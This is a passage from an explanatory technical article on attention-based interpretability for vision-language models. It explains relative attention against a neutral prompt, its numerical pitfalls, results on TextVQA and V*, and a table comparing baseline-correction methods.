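The comparison is especially clean in LLaVA-1.5, one of the tested models. Its image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the image tokens, including any artifacts, are identical in both runs. If an artifact gets a weight of 0.20 under both the question and the neutral prompt, its relative attention is 1, while a street sign whose weight rises from 0.01 under the neutral prompt to 0.04 under the question has a relative attention of 4.

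Division also avoids the problem with the three patches. Dividing the photograph's weights by the average ones gives 0.6 for the corner and 1.4 for both the sky and the hull, which correctly shows that nothing has changed between those two. Within a single head, each patch's ratio depends only on the change in its logit, apart from a factor common to all patches. This no longer holds exactly once the weights are averaged over heads, as they are here.

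Division can magnify tiny numbers. A patch whose attention rises from 0.0001 to 0.0008 gets a relative attention of 8, twice the street sign's, though it still receives almost no attention. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which applies the idea to aerial and satellite images, adds a small constant to the denominator, while *Thinking Without Images* (2026) subtracts the neutral map instead of dividing by it.

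### What relative attention can show

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They compared the relative attention inside the box containing the answer with the average for all boxes of the same size. In most layers of all four models, the answer's box received more than the average. This was equally true when the model answered wrongly.

Relative attention can locate the part of an image that a question is about, but the model may attend to the right part, such as a street sign, and still misread it. If the map looks much the same for right and wrong answers, it can't explain why the model gave one answer and not the other.

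They then used the maps to choose part of the image, enlarged that part and gave it to the model along with the original. With LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8 to 55.2 per cent. On V*, a set of questions about small details in very large images, it rose from 42.4 to 62.3 per cent. Most of the gain on V* came from first dividing the image into blocks and making a map for each. Without this step, accuracy reached only 47.6 per cent.

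The extra view changed the model's answers, which is better evidence than overlap with an outline. It shows that the selected regions contained information the model could use, but not that the model had relied on them for its original answer. Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons include gradient-based maps and separate object detectors but not attention without the division, so they don't show how much the division contributed. Weighting attention by gradients, which needs no neutral prompt, did slightly better on TextVQA (56.1 per cent) and worse on V* (57.1 per cent).

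Comparing against a neutral prompt can also remove too much. If the question is "What is the main object in this picture?", a general description would focus on the same object, so the boat's relative attention might be close to 1. The method doesn't apply to ViT-Base, because an ordinary image classifier has no prompt to change.

### How the methods compare

Subtraction and division, unlike the bootstrap, can change the ranking of the patches, so an ordinary deletion test would show whether they make a map more faithful. None of these studies reports that comparison for a vision transformer classifier.

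| Method | What it compares | What it can remove | What it can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap baseline (Chung and Laletin) | A patch's attention with attention on static | Weights no higher than static usually receives | Artifact tokens and other irrelevant patches with high weights |
| Selective inference (Shiraishi and colleagues) | A region's brightness with the rest of the image, given that the model chose that region | Whole regions whose difference in brightness could be noise | Irrelevant regions that really are brighter or darker |
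| K-sigma filter (Ayyar and colleagues) | A score with the mean and spread of the same head's scores | Diffuse attention within a head | Rare, strong scores, including artifact tokens |
| Dataset-average subtraction (Merlo and colleagues) | A patch's attention with the average at that position | Biases tied to a position in the image | Artifact tokens that move with the background |
| Relative attention (Zhang and colleagues) | A patch's attention under a question with its attention under a neutral prompt | Attention that doesn't depend on the question | Attention that the question attracts but the answer doesn't depend on |
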